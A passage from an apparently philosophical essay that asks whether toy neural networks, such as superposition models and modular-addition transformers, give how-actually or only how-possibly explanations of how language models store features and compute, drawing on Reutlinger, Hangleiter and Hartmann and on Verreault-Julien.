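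The triangle also shows the limits of such storage. If only one feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the network restores all three values exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel out and the stored numbers are all zero. An empty input is stored the same way, so no read-out could tell the two inputs apart.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) supports their result by proving that features must fall into separate groups of this kind if they use up all the available capacity, which trained toy networks nearly do. The suspicion also has support, since Shi and colleagues describe a related toy model, with a quadratic objective, whose features tend to form one large block instead of the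 ReLU network's small shapes.

### What the researchers put in by hand

Elhage and colleagues assumed that features are sparse and independent, and generated their data that way, on the grounds that most things in the world are rare. Most words in a text, for instance, do not refer to Martin Luther King. Sparsity is plausible for many features of real text, but independence is not, because a text that mentions King is also more likely to mention civil rights.

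They also knew exactly what the features were, because each was one of the numbers in the input, so they could count how many the network stored by reading its weights. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, and researchers haven't agreed on a definition that would produce one. The paper tentatively defines a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Most attempts to recover the features from a real model's activations use dictionary learning.

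The third assumption is the loss, which rewards the network for reconstructing every feature. A language model is instead trained to predict the next token, and it can discard any feature that does not help. The importance weights are meant to represent this difference, but the researchers chose them too.

Superposition is still a how-actually explanation of how the toy networks restore more features than they have dimensions, because the features are known and the directions can be read off the weights. Elhage and colleagues call it the "ground truth" of the model. For large networks, the same result removes an apparent impossibility, much like the ladder in Dray's baseball story. It shows one way a layer with a few thousand dimensions could keep track of many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

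Polysemantic neurons are not enough to show that a network uses superposition, because they have other possible causes. If a network stores two features in perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to its neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe toy experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons formed even though the network had room for every feature. The random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for several features, and training did not separate them. Inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone would be like inferring strong prejudice from a segregated city in Schelling's model, where mild preferences are enough to produce segregation.

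### When features occur together

Elhage and colleagues had already tested some features that were not independent. When two features always occurred together, training tended to put them at right angles. If there was too little room, they ended up side by side, and with still less room they merged into one direction that stored their average. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where they could not interfere in practice.

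Correlations between inputs also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares how ten separately trained networks each arrange six classes in two dimensions. The average similarity between the arrangements was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when all of them were correlated.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the network of Elhage and colleagues but replaced the synthetic features with the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. The list of features was still known, but the correlations between them now came from real text.

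In this setting, interference can help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so the network can store them in similar directions, and the presence of "December" then adds to the evidence for "Christmas". The effect was especially clear for words related to the Beatles. These words are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions, and the network barely restored them when they appeared alone but did much better in context. In 81 percent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the result. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias kept the network from wrongly detecting it.

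Prieto and colleagues found more of this helpful overlap when the network had few dimensions or when training used weight decay. Keeping features apart and filtering out the interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every stored feature, so for 10,000 words the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If the network instead keeps only the main patterns of co-occurrence, the sum is about the number of dimensions, for example 1,000. Weight decay therefore favours the second solution.

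A network can use both kinds of storage at once. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear read-out was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a non-linear one. The standard account, in which a network spreads features apart and filters out the interference that remains, therefore describes only part of what happens with realistic data.

The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order in the network's weights, although the network never did any arithmetic. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and this pattern alone can produce the circle. With more dimensions, the circle disappeared because the months had room to be at right angles to one another.

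The circles in modular addition networks have a different origin. Every pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so no two numbers occur together more often than any others. Prieto and colleagues say that these networks have "value-coding" features, which store a quantity needed for the calculation, here a sine or cosine. When they removed everything except the sines and cosines from the embeddings of a small modular addition network, accuracy fell only to 94 percent, but it fell to 3 percent when they removed just the sines and cosines.

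A circle of months inside a language model could therefore reflect only which months people mention together. The model could still use that circle to add by rotation.

### Computing with shared neurons

The networks so far have only stored and restored features. A language model also has to compute new features from stored ones, and it is less clear that shared neurons can do this. Elhage and colleagues tested this by having a network compute absolute values. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can serve 20 features. They gave a network with 40 neurons 100 features of decreasing importance, with values between −1 and 1. Each neuron served only one feature when the features were always active, but every neuron served many when each feature was active a thousandth of the time.

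In one recurring pattern, a neuron might receive feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and pass its activation to output A with weight 1/2 and to output B with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it adds the correct 1 to output A but a spurious 4 to output B. If B is −1, the activation is 1/2, so it adds the correct 1 to output B and only a spurious 1/4 to output A. Nearly all the interference therefore falls on output B. A second neuron strongly reduces output B whenever A is positive, and the ReLU at the output turns the resulting negative number into zero.

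In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a harder test called compressed computation, in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the others, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a flaw in the set-up. The features passed through random directions that overlapped slightly, which mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. In effect, the network was learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is the unintended mixture. The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed M. It also disappeared immediately when they took a network trained with M and continued training it without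 M. The advantage had come from fitting the mixture rather than from computing 100 functions.

One of the same researchers then found a version that appears to work. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the source of the mixture and trained on the fourth power of the errors. With the usual squared errors, the network still computed only half of the 100 functions. With the fourth power, it computed all of them about equally well. The change matters because higher powers give large errors more weight. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 1/2 when errors are squared, but four times as much when they are raised to the fourth power. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had the same effect.

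Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights detect which set is active. To test this, they placed the activations produced by one feature on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with sets of equal size, the strongest output was then the second feature. A simplified network with the same sets of neurons and three adjustable numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for a network that handles only half the features.

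*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts this as a case of computation in superposition, and the evidence for it is strong. However, the network has only one hidden layer, and on average only two of its features are active at a time. It also consistently underestimates its outputs, which limits interference with inactive features. It needed a special loss, since squared error produced shared storage in the original toy model but not shared computation in this one. Language models are trained with neither loss. Evidence that a network stores features in superposition is therefore not evidence that it also computes with them in superposition.

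Theoretical results suggest a similar difference between storing features and computing with them. Shi and colleagues review a theorem by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that combine pairs of on-or-off features, for instance to detect that both are on. If only a few features are active at once, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. But the number of combinations that a network can compute grows no faster than about m²/log m if the network has a fixed number of layers, has limited precision, and must be able to produce any chosen set of combinations in any order. A network built for one particular set may need less width.

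Even an untrained network can appear to compute such combinations. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that in suitable one-layer networks with random weights, a linear read-out can detect whether both features in any given pair are on. Finding a combined feature in a network's activations therefore does not show that training produced it.

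## Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann on when a toy model explains

Elhage and colleagues called their small networks toy models, a term researchers in many sciences use for models far simpler than what they represent. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, ask when such a model explains how something actually happens and when it explains only how it could happen. They do not discuss neural networks, so applying their account to these small networks extends it.

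Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann say that a toy model has three features. It is extremely simple, including only a few of the factors behind a phenomenon. It is strongly idealized, omitting or deliberately distorting much of what is really there. And it refers to a target, the phenomenon that scientists want to learn about. Schelling's checkerboard model has all three, with racial segregation as its target. Simplicity and idealization come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between toy models and other models.

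Whether a small network refers to a target depends on how researchers use it. Elhage and colleagues built their networks to study how larger ones might store features. The modular addition network is a toy model of a language model only when someone uses it to explain how the language model adds. When researchers explain how the small network itself adds, that network is the target and the clock algorithm is a simplified model of it.

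### Truth and grasp

Most theories of explanation require the explanans to be at least approximately true. Reutlinger and colleagues call this the *veridicality condition*. Toy models seem to violate it. Unlike people in Chicago, Schelling's agents always know the types of their neighbours, can move whenever they are discontented, and have no incomes.

Their answer builds on the philosopher Michael Strevens's "simple view", according to which people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. Their *refined simple view* allows for two kinds of understanding:

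- A scientist has how-actually understanding of a phenomenon if a model provides a how-actually explanation of it and the scientist grasps the model.
- A scientist has how-possibly understanding of a phenomenon if a model provides a how-possibly explanation of it and the scientist grasps the model.

Only how-actually explanations must meet the veridicality condition. Reutlinger and colleagues leave the question of what grasping is to cognitive science, but suggest that it is sometimes the ability to picture how the model behaves.

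Understanding requires grasping, so a more accurate model can provide less understanding if it is harder to grasp. Their example is the sociologist Peter Hedström's simulation of youth unemployment in Stockholm, whose 87,924 agents have ages, marital statuses and work histories based on demographic data. It is much more realistic than the checkerboard, but probably too complicated for anyone to grasp. By the same reasoning, a complete list of the calculations behind a language model's answer "February" would be true but would give nobody understanding.

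Grasping an explanation is also not enough for scientific understanding. Astrology is easy to follow but provides no such understanding. Similarly, the clock algorithm is easy to picture, but that is not evidence that a language model uses it.

### The Sun and one planet

To calculate the Earth's orbit, a physicist can assume that the Earth and the Sun are the only bodies and that gravity is the only force between them. Together with Newton's laws, these assumptions imply that the orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The assumptions are false, because there are other planets. But Newton's laws apply to those planets too, so the physicist can add their pull and calculate the orbit more accurately. The correction is small, since even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the simple model is approximately true.

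Reutlinger and colleagues call this an *embedded* toy model, because it is a model of a well-confirmed framework theory, here Newtonian mechanics. An embedded model provides a how-actually explanation if the theory lets scientists interpret and justify the model's idealizations in a way that satisfies the veridicality condition.

*Autonomous* toy models do not belong to any such theory. One example is the checkerboard. Another is the Drăgulescu–Yakovenko model from econophysics, a field that applies the mathematics of physics to economies. In this model, two randomly chosen agents pool all their money, then one receives a random share and the other gets the rest. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of incomes whose general shape resembles that of many real economies. The model borrows its mathematics from the theory of molecules colliding in a gas, but the evidence for that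 theory does not confirm it as a theory of economies.

Philosophers have proposed three ways to show that an idealized model is true of its target. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that none of them works for every autonomous model.

*De-idealization*, which Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann take from Ernan McMullin, means replacing a model's false assumptions with more accurate ones, such as by adding the other planets. Without a framework theory, scientists have no general guide to what to add or how much difference it will make.

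*Minimalism*, which Strevens defends, treats each idealization as a true statement that some factor makes no difference. Schelling's model leaves out income, so a minimalist would have to show that income makes no difference to segregation, which is far from clear.

*Dispositionalism*, associated with Nancy Cartwright and Andreas Hüttemann, treats the model as a true description of how its target would behave if nothing interfered. In real cities many things interfere, so scientists also need laws for how the influences combine, which quantum mechanics has but Schelling's model lacks.

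### Looking for a framework theory

The equations of the *forward pass*, the calculation by which a network turns an input into an output, are a good candidate for a framework theory of a small network's own behaviour. The clock algorithm is an idealized description of that calculation. Researchers know the equations exactly and can use them to calculate what the clock algorithm leaves out. The removal tests by Nanda's team justify ignoring that remainder when explaining the correct answers. On this reading, the clock algorithm is an embedded toy model of the small network and provides a how-actually explanation of its sums.

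The small network and language models share the same forward-pass equations, but these equations do not embed the small network in a theory of language models. They determine what a network computes once its weights are fixed, but not which weights training will produce. A language model could contain weights that add by rotation or weights that look up a memorized table, and the same equations would describe the forward pass in either case.

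Researchers also know the rule that produces the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that a network's design, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can measure every weight at every step of training. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Researchers can always apply the learning rule by training another language model, but that only produces another model to interpret, whereas a physicist can work out how Jupiter changes the Earth's orbit without reproducing the solar system.

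Physicists face a similar difficulty with quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks. At low energies they can solve its equations only with large computer simulations, which are hard to understand. The MIT bag model is simpler. It treats a particle such as a proton as a hard sphere with quarks moving freely inside. The theory inspired the model, and an informal story connects the two, but Reutlinger and colleagues do not count the model as embedded because it is not a model of the theory. They leave open what kind of understanding it provides. The small networks may be closest to this case, because researchers know the equations of training but connect small networks to large ones by informal arguments about sparse features or shared design.

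#### Theorems about storage

Mathematical results about how many features a layer can hold are another candidate for a framework theory. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) assume that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. They ask how many dimensions, m, a layer needs to hold n features if at most k are active at once.

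The number of dimensions m needed depends on how the features are read out. If any method is allowed, m need only grow in proportion to k log(n/k), a classical result from *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature has to be recoverable by a weighted sum of the activations, Garg and colleagues prove that m proportional to k² log n is enough, and that m must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(n/k). Doubling the number of active features k therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second.

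An example shows the idea behind the k² log n result. Suppose up to ten features are active, each with a value between −1 and 1, and the largest acceptable error is 0.1. If the directions of any two features overlap by less than 0.01, the total interference with any one feature stays below 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Random directions have overlaps this small if there are enough dimensions.

These theorems are certain, but they show only that suitable arrangements of directions exist. They are consistent with a network that stores its features in pentagons and with one that drops most of its features, so they don't explain why a trained network does either. They also cover recovering every sparse input to within a fixed error, whereas training the toy network minimizes its average error. Similarly, geometry describes ellipses, but scientists needed physics to explain why planets move in them.

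#### Theories of training

A theory of what training produces would come closer. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, developed one for the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with 10,000 equally important features of which about 50 were active at a time. When the network had few dimensions, training gave one group of features substantial directions and left the rest out almost entirely, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the researchers added dimensions, the represented group grew until it included every feature.

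Guo and colleagues predicted where this happens by treating interference as random noise and comparing the loss from representing a feature with the loss from leaving it out. For sparse features, the predicted critical number of dimensions is proportional to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. In their main example, this is 50 × log 200, or about 265, times a constant. The formula has the same form as the classical compressed-sensing result, and it matched the trained networks well.

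Unlike the storage theorems, this theory predicts which arrangement training will reach, but it has been confirmed only on the toy networks themselves. Similarly, an exact theory of how checkerboards segregate would not make Schelling's model an embedded model of Chicago unless the theory were also well confirmed for cities.

Theories of modular addition have the same limitation, and some do not cover the network that Nanda's team studied. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network would learn waves rather than another solution. A network's *margin* is the smallest lead that the correct answer has over the best wrong one across all pairs of numbers, after the weights are rescaled to a standard overall size. Some solutions without single-frequency waves also get every sum right, but they have smaller margins. Morwani and colleagues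 prove that, in networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs, every solution with the largest possible margin has neurons that each use a single frequency and together use all the frequencies.

For a modulus of 113, the theorem applies to networks with at least 448 neurons and implies that they use all 56 frequencies. The transformer that Nanda's team studied used five. This does not contradict the theorem, because a transformer is a different kind of network, but it shows that the prediction can be far off when the design changes.

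Other theories also depend on special conditions. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that waves emerge one at a time in a two-layer network with squaring neurons, but says that explaining precisely why they emerge is an open problem. He et al., who later traced the competition between frequencies, also rely mainly on squaring neurons in their proofs, while most of their experiments use ReLU. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) derives how quickly a toy network learns without superposition, but relies on experiments for networks with superposition.

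Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a general theory of deep learning is on its way, but they list modular arithmetic among several cases that researchers have solved separately, and write that "no unified framework has emerged". They also consider the formal definition of a feature an open problem. Both small networks are therefore currently autonomous as models of language models.

That could change even if the networks stay the same. Astronomers described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton's theory explained them. A confirmed theory of training could likewise embed the small networks later, if it showed how their mechanisms change with more layers, more data and a different task.

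For now, the three defences of idealized models do not help much. No theory exists to guide de-idealization. A minimalist would have to claim that the differences between the small networks and a language model do not affect the mechanism, but fixing the attention weights was enough to replace the clock algorithm with the pizza algorithm. A dispositionalist could say that transformers trained only on sums tend to learn rotation. That may be true of some designs, but nobody has a law for how this tendency combines with the demands of predicting text.

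### What a how-possibly explanation is good for

Reutlinger and colleagues argue that how-possibly understanding is valuable in its own right because it serves three functions. Both small networks serve all three.

The *modal function* of a toy model is to show what is possible or necessary. Schelling's model, for example, shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice. The small networks show that a network can add without memorizing sums and can store features without giving each one its own dimension. For storage, the theorems already establish that suitable directions exist, and the trained network shows that ordinary training can find them.

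The *heuristic function* is to help scientists build better models. In the Drăgulescu–Yakovenko model, agents put all their money into every exchange. A later model lets them save some of it and fits real income data better. Prieto and colleagues took a similar step when they replaced the superposition network's independent features with words from Wikipedia. Reutlinger and colleagues mention the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli's argument that toy models can lead to how-actually models only if scientists add true information about the target. The Wikipedia data add such information, although it is about text and not the inside of a language model. The clock algorithm for modular addition gives researchers something definite to look for in a language model, namely activations that follow the sine and cosine of a number.

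Toy models serve a *pedagogical function* by giving students problems they can work out by hand, such as when two features should share one dimension, or how to add 8 and 6 on a clock face. Exercises with an embedded model prepare students to apply the framework theory to harder cases, while exercises with an autonomous model teach them to use the model itself for its modal and heuristic functions. A student who has mastered the clock algorithm is therefore ready to test whether a language model uses it, but has not yet learned how language models add.

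### A network is also something to experiment on

One objection to applying this account to trained networks is that Reutlinger and colleagues restrict it to mathematical models. In a footnote they set aside material models, such as Watson and Crick's metal model of DNA and the simple organisms that biologists study in place of more complicated ones. A trained network is partly like such an organism, because researchers can remove its components, retrain it under new conditions and discover mechanisms that nobody designed, such as the pizza algorithm.

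Unlike a checkerboard and the city it models, fruit flies and humans are both animals. They share ancestors and many genes, so biologists can cautiously generalize from flies to humans without deriving either from a framework theory. Similarly, the modular addition network and a language model are both transformers trained by gradually adjusting their weights. The superposition network has less in common with a language model, because it is not a transformer and its designers chose its features.

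The counterpart to shared ancestry would be evidence that networks trained in different ways tend to develop the same mechanisms. Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different designs, and even image and language models, come to represent their inputs in similar ways, increasingly so as they grow larger and perform better. But they caution that the extent of this convergence is unknown and depends on how researchers measure similarity. The variety among small modular addition networks is another reason for doubt. So the objection shows that something other than a framework theory could link a small network to a large one, but some link is still needed, just as researchers still need to study humans after finding a result in flies.

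### A different view of toy models

Nguyen (2019), in *It's Not a Game*, rejects the assumption behind the puzzle, that a model must resemble its target to represent it accurately. For Nguyen, a toy model is accurate if people who interpret it properly draw true conclusions about the target. Sullivan explains in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that segregation is inevitable on Schelling's board, but that on Nguyen's view the proper conclusion about a real city is only that weak preferences make it susceptible to segregation.

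One could interpret the modular addition network in the same way, as showing that transformers that learn modular sums are susceptible to adding by rotation. If they are, the network represents language models accurately in this respect, despite the differences between them. But a city can be susceptible to segregation through weak preferences and still be segregated because of discriminatory laws. So on Nguyen's view too, the small network alone would not explain why the language model answered "February".

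### Autonomous models can still explain

The autonomy of the small networks does not show that they can provide only how-possibly explanations. Reutlinger and colleagues claim that some autonomous toy models fail to provide how-actually understanding, and explicitly do not claim that all of them fail. They count Schelling's model among the failures because we cannot tell from the model or the available evidence whether it identifies the factors that actually produced segregation.

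Either a theory or direct evidence can fill such a gap. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target *link uncertainty*, and applies the term to machine-learning models that scientists use to study things like skin cancer. The term also fits the small networks, whose target is a language model.

Researchers can't rerun the history of Chicago with different preferences, but they can intervene in a language model as often as they like. If these interventions showed that a particular model stores months as angles and adds the angles to get "February", the rotation explanation would meet the veridicality condition for that answer, even without a general theory of training. Researchers would still need a theory to explain why training produced that mechanism and to predict whether the next language model will have it.

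## Verreault-Julien on what a claim of possible explanation says

Reutlinger and colleagues exempt how-possibly explanations from the veridicality condition, so on their account such an explanation need not be true. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, treats a how-possibly explanation as a claim that something is possible, and that claim is true or false. Verreault-Julien's doctoral thesis gives the argument at greater length, with examples mostly from economics and biology. Applying the argument to modular addition and superposition extends it to new cases.

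### The two forms

Let p stand for the explanandum and q for the explanans. A how-actually explanation has the form

p because q

and a how-possibly explanation has the form

◇(p because q)

The diamond means "it is possible that". For the month question, p is "the language model answers 'February'" and q is "its weights add months as angles on a circle". "Because" stands for whatever relation one's theory of explanation requires, such as q causing p or implying it by a law.

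The diamond covers the whole claim because any part of it may be in doubt. With Schelling's checkerboard and modular addition, the doubt was about q, since nobody questioned that cities were segregated or that networks could get sums right. With superposition, it was unclear whether p itself was possible, that is, whether a layer could represent more features than it has dimensions.

The "because q" inside the brackets also matters, since without it the claim is ◇p, which means only that p can happen. This matches the distinction in *How to Explain How-Possibly* between demonstrating that something is possible and explaining how it is possible.

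Theories of explanation set two sorts of conditions. *Internal conditions* concern an explanation's form, and *external conditions* concern whether it matches the world. In Hempel's main model, for example, the internal conditions require the premises to include a law and imply the conclusion, and the external conditions require the premises to be true. The phlogiston theory met the internal conditions but not the external ones. A list of true statements that do not imply the conclusion meets only the external ones.

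For Verreault-Julien, how-actually and how-possibly explanations differ in both form and external conditions. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", and a how-possibly explanation adds a diamond, ◇(p because q). The external conditions for "p because q" are that p and q are true and that q is why p happened. For ◇(p because q), all of this only has to be possible, in the same sense throughout. This still excludes some claims. Young-earth creationists believe that a single flood carved the Grand Canyon, but no flood could have done that, so "it is causally possible that the flood carved the canyon" is false.

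Anything actual is possible, so a true how-actually explanation makes the matching how-possibly claim true as well. The reverse does not hold. Verreault-Julien points out that a how-possibly claim can have full support even when there is no evidence for the how-actually claim, or good evidence against it. Suppose researchers discovered that a certain language model looks up "February" in a memorized table. It would then be false that this model answers by rotation, but it might still be true that a language model could have learned to do so, and evidence from other models might have established this beyond doubt. Hempel's scale of more and less confirmed explanations cannot represent this case, because it measures only the support for "p because q".

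### Models as evidence

On this account, a model is not an explanation of either kind, because explanations consist of statements and many models are not statements. The MONIAC, for example, is a machine that represents an economy with flowing water. When scientists say that a model explains something, Verreault-Julien takes them to mean that it gives good reason to believe a claim of the form "p because q". Other models give reason to believe only ◇(p because q).

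The economist Robert Sugden describes one way a model can provide such reasons. If q causes p in the model, and both p and q occur in the world, then there is some reason to believe that q causes p in the world too. In the small network that Nanda's team studied, rotation causes correct sums. A language model also gives correct sums, at least about months. To complete Sugden's inference, someone would have to find the rotation inside the language model, because studying the small network cannot show that it occurs there.

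The philosopher Raphael van Riel objects that models cannot provide how-possibly explanations, because many of them describe things that could not exist. Physicists model water as a collection of particles and also as a continuous fluid, and it cannot be both. Verreault-Julien replies that "possibly" applies to a claim about the world, and the model is only evidence for that claim. For example, the features in the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues are statistically independent, while some features of real text always depend on each other. That difference alone does not make it impossible for a language model to use superposition. Verreault-Julien grants, however, that a model may be weaker evidence the further its assumptions are from anything possible. The assumption of independence did matter, since Prieto's team found a different kind of storage when they used real word frequencies.

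### Four kinds of possibility

"It is possible" means little until one says which kind of possibility is meant. A solid uranium sphere a kilometre across is logically possible, but the laws of nature rule it out because a chain reaction would start long before it reached that size. The same laws allow a gold sphere this large, even if none exists. Verreault-Julien leaves the choice of which kind to the scientists who make the claim. They are usually interested in causal possibility, because logic alone excludes very little.

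In a chapter of *Modeling the Possible* (2025), edited by Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, Verreault-Julien applies this distinction to neural networks that neuroscientists use as models of the visual system. Mathematicians have proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough neurons. If the brain's processing of an image is such a function, some network can approximate it. The theorem establishes this mathematical possibility but leaves the causal possibility open, because it neither guarantees that training will find the right weights nor shows how the brain computes the function.

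For modular addition, such a theorem would establish even less, because a network with enough neurons could just store all 12,769 sums modulo 113. The theorem therefore supports ◇p, that a network can get the sums right, but not the claim that a network can get them right because it rotates.

For the two small-network results, at least four readings of the diamond are worth separating.

| Reading | Modular addition | Superposition | Do the small networks establish it? |
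|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Some weights make a network add correctly by rotation. | Some weights let a layer restore more sparse features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. | Yes |
| Causal, small setting | Training a small network on sums can produce such weights. | Training a small network to restore sparse features can produce such weights. | Yes |
| Causal, large setting | Training a language model on text can make it answer month questions by rotation. | Training a language model on text can make it keep track of more features than dimensions by overlapping their directions. | No |
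| Epistemic | Nothing known rules out that this language model answers "February" by rotation. | Nothing known rules out that this language model stores its features in superposition. | Not on their own |

The trained networks show that the possibility claim is true on its mathematical reading, because weights that exist are possible. This result extends fairly easily to large networks because, apart from details of design, a large transformer has room for a small one's weights. Some setting of a language model's weights would therefore make it rotate.

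The causal reading is just as secure in the small setting, because training did produce these mechanisms. But it needs its conditions stated, such as ordinary attention for the clock algorithm, and a ReLU and sparse features for superposition.

The small networks do not establish the causal reading for large language models, because none of them learned to predict ordinary text. There are also reasons to doubt that the result carries over. There are only 144 combinations of a month and a number from one to twelve, so a language model might memorize them all instead of learning a general method. In the superposition case, a language model's training does not reward it for restoring every feature, unlike the toy network's training.

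Philosophers sometimes nest one kind of possibility inside another, and Knuuttila and colleagues' volume includes examples. A nested claim fits the small networks well: for all they show, it may be causally possible for training on text to produce rotation. A single language model that rotates would show that this is causally possible, but one that uses a table would not refute the claim, since another might still learn to rotate.

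Whether the epistemic reading is true depends on what researchers know about the language model at a given time. It was already true before anyone had analysed a small network, because nobody had ruled rotation out. It would become false if researchers found that the model gets "February" from a table, but the mathematical claim and the causal claim about small networks would remain true.

### Brandon, Forber and just-so stories

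Earlier, the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon had treated the difference between the two kinds of explanation as one of degree, with how-possibly explanations having less evidence behind them. Patrick Forber, also a philosopher of biology, replies that an explanation with incomplete evidence is only a tentative how-actually explanation, and that a real how-possibly explanation answers a different question. In his account, a *global* how-possibly explanation shows that some process could produce a certain kind of change in idealized populations. A *local* one shows that a known process could have produced what biologists observe in a real population, given what they know about it.

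Verreault-Julien thinks the two accounts are closer than they seem. Both lead to claims of the form ◇(p because q), and they differ mainly over what kind of possibility is meant and which parts of the claim must be actual. Evidence too weak to establish a how-actually explanation may still be enough to establish a how-possibly one.

In Forber's terms, the small networks provide something like a global how-possibly explanation, because they show what training can do with idealized data. A local how-possibly explanation of "February" would start from one language model and have to fit what researchers know about its weights and training text.

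Critics often worry that how-possibly explanations are too easy to invent. In Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, the camel gets its hump because it keeps saying "Humph!" instead of working. The story has the form of an explanation, but we learn nothing about camels from it. Biologists use the phrase "just-so story" for evolutionary accounts that seem to have no better support. Forber accepts that local how-possibly explanations are just-so stories in the sense that they speculate about the past, and he sees no harm in the speculation as long as everyone recognizes it as such.

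Verreault-Julien wants to keep the two apart but admits to having no general test for doing so. Verreault-Julien instead proposes that anyone who offers a how-possibly explanation should state what kind of possibility they are claiming, so that others can ask for evidence for that kind of possibility. For example, someone could say that a language model answers "February" because its weights contain a picture of a wall calendar, on which it moves a marker forward six places. This would produce the right answer, and perhaps nobody has strictly ruled it out. Rotation has better support because training has produced it in some networks. But as an account of a language model, it too would be a just-so story if the only evidence for it were that it gives the right answer.

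### Learning what cannot happen

Scientists also learn from models of things that cannot exist. By modelling a perpetual motion machine under the actual laws of physics, they can see why it would stop. Such a model supports a claim of the form ¬◇(p because q), which means "it is not possible that p because q". Verreault-Julien considers such claims as valuable as claims of possibility. Either kind of claim is most informative when people had believed the opposite.

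The small networks support claims of both sorts. Work on modular addition showed that, contrary to earlier suspicion, networks trained on sums can do more than memorize. It also showed that a pizza network with only one circle cannot get every sum right when the modulus is even.

The superposition network showed that a layer with m dimensions can keep track of more than m features. But if the layer stores that many features as a sum of directions, some different combinations of features must produce the same activations, as happened with the triangle, so the method depends on most combinations being rare.

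Claims of mathematical impossibility carry over to language models more readily than claims of causal possibility. If no weights can do something, no amount of training on text can achieve it, whereas training that produces a result in one setting may not produce it in another. Impossibility claims also depend on conditions. For example, the limit on storage applies to a language model only if its layers store features as sums of directions.

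### An accurate model that does not explain

Nguyen holds that the checkerboard accurately represents a city's susceptibility to segregation, and thinks it plausible that such models provide how-actually explanations. Verreault-Julien has since used the account of possible explanations to argue that Nguyen is right about accuracy and Reutlinger and colleagues are right about explanation.

The argument concerns *dispositions*, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A mug is fragile if it would break when struck. Suppose a fragile mug is safely packed in a box, and someone crushes the whole box with enormous force. The mug breaks, but not because it was fragile. So a disposition can be real and the outcome can be just what it would have produced, even though the disposition isn't the reason for that outcome.

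Verreault-Julien thinks segregation is probably like this. Mild preferences have the power to segregate a city, and many cities are segregated. But surveys suggest that many people want to live where their own group is the majority, and some researchers attribute segregation to discrimination in housing. If they are right, the cities would be segregated even if nobody had mild preferences. The explanandum and the disposition in the explanans are then both actual, and only the "because" is merely possible.

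One could object that an explanans about mild preferences is hardly true of a city where few people have them. The example of months in a language model avoids this difficulty. A model might represent the months on a circle, which it could use for rotation, and might answer "February", but get the answer in some other way, as seems to happen in one of Meta's Llama models. The rotation account would then be right about the circle and the answer but wrong about the link between them. This is a realistic worry because Prieto and colleagues found that word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle.

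Verreault-Julien tests the link by asking whether the explanandum would still have occurred without the explanans. For a language model, researchers can remove the circle and see whether the answer changes. The test can mislead when the model has a backup method. If the model produced its answer by rotation but would have used a table once the circle was gone, removing the circle would leave the answer unchanged.

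Another objection to the dispositional account is that it makes how-possibly explanations trivial, because almost any disposition would explain something in some imaginable world. Verreault-Julien answers that scientists can restrict the diamond to worlds close to the actual one. For rotation, this raises the question of how close training on sums is to training on text. The two share a learning rule and much of their design, but their data and training objectives differ greatly.

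### Possibility from ignorance

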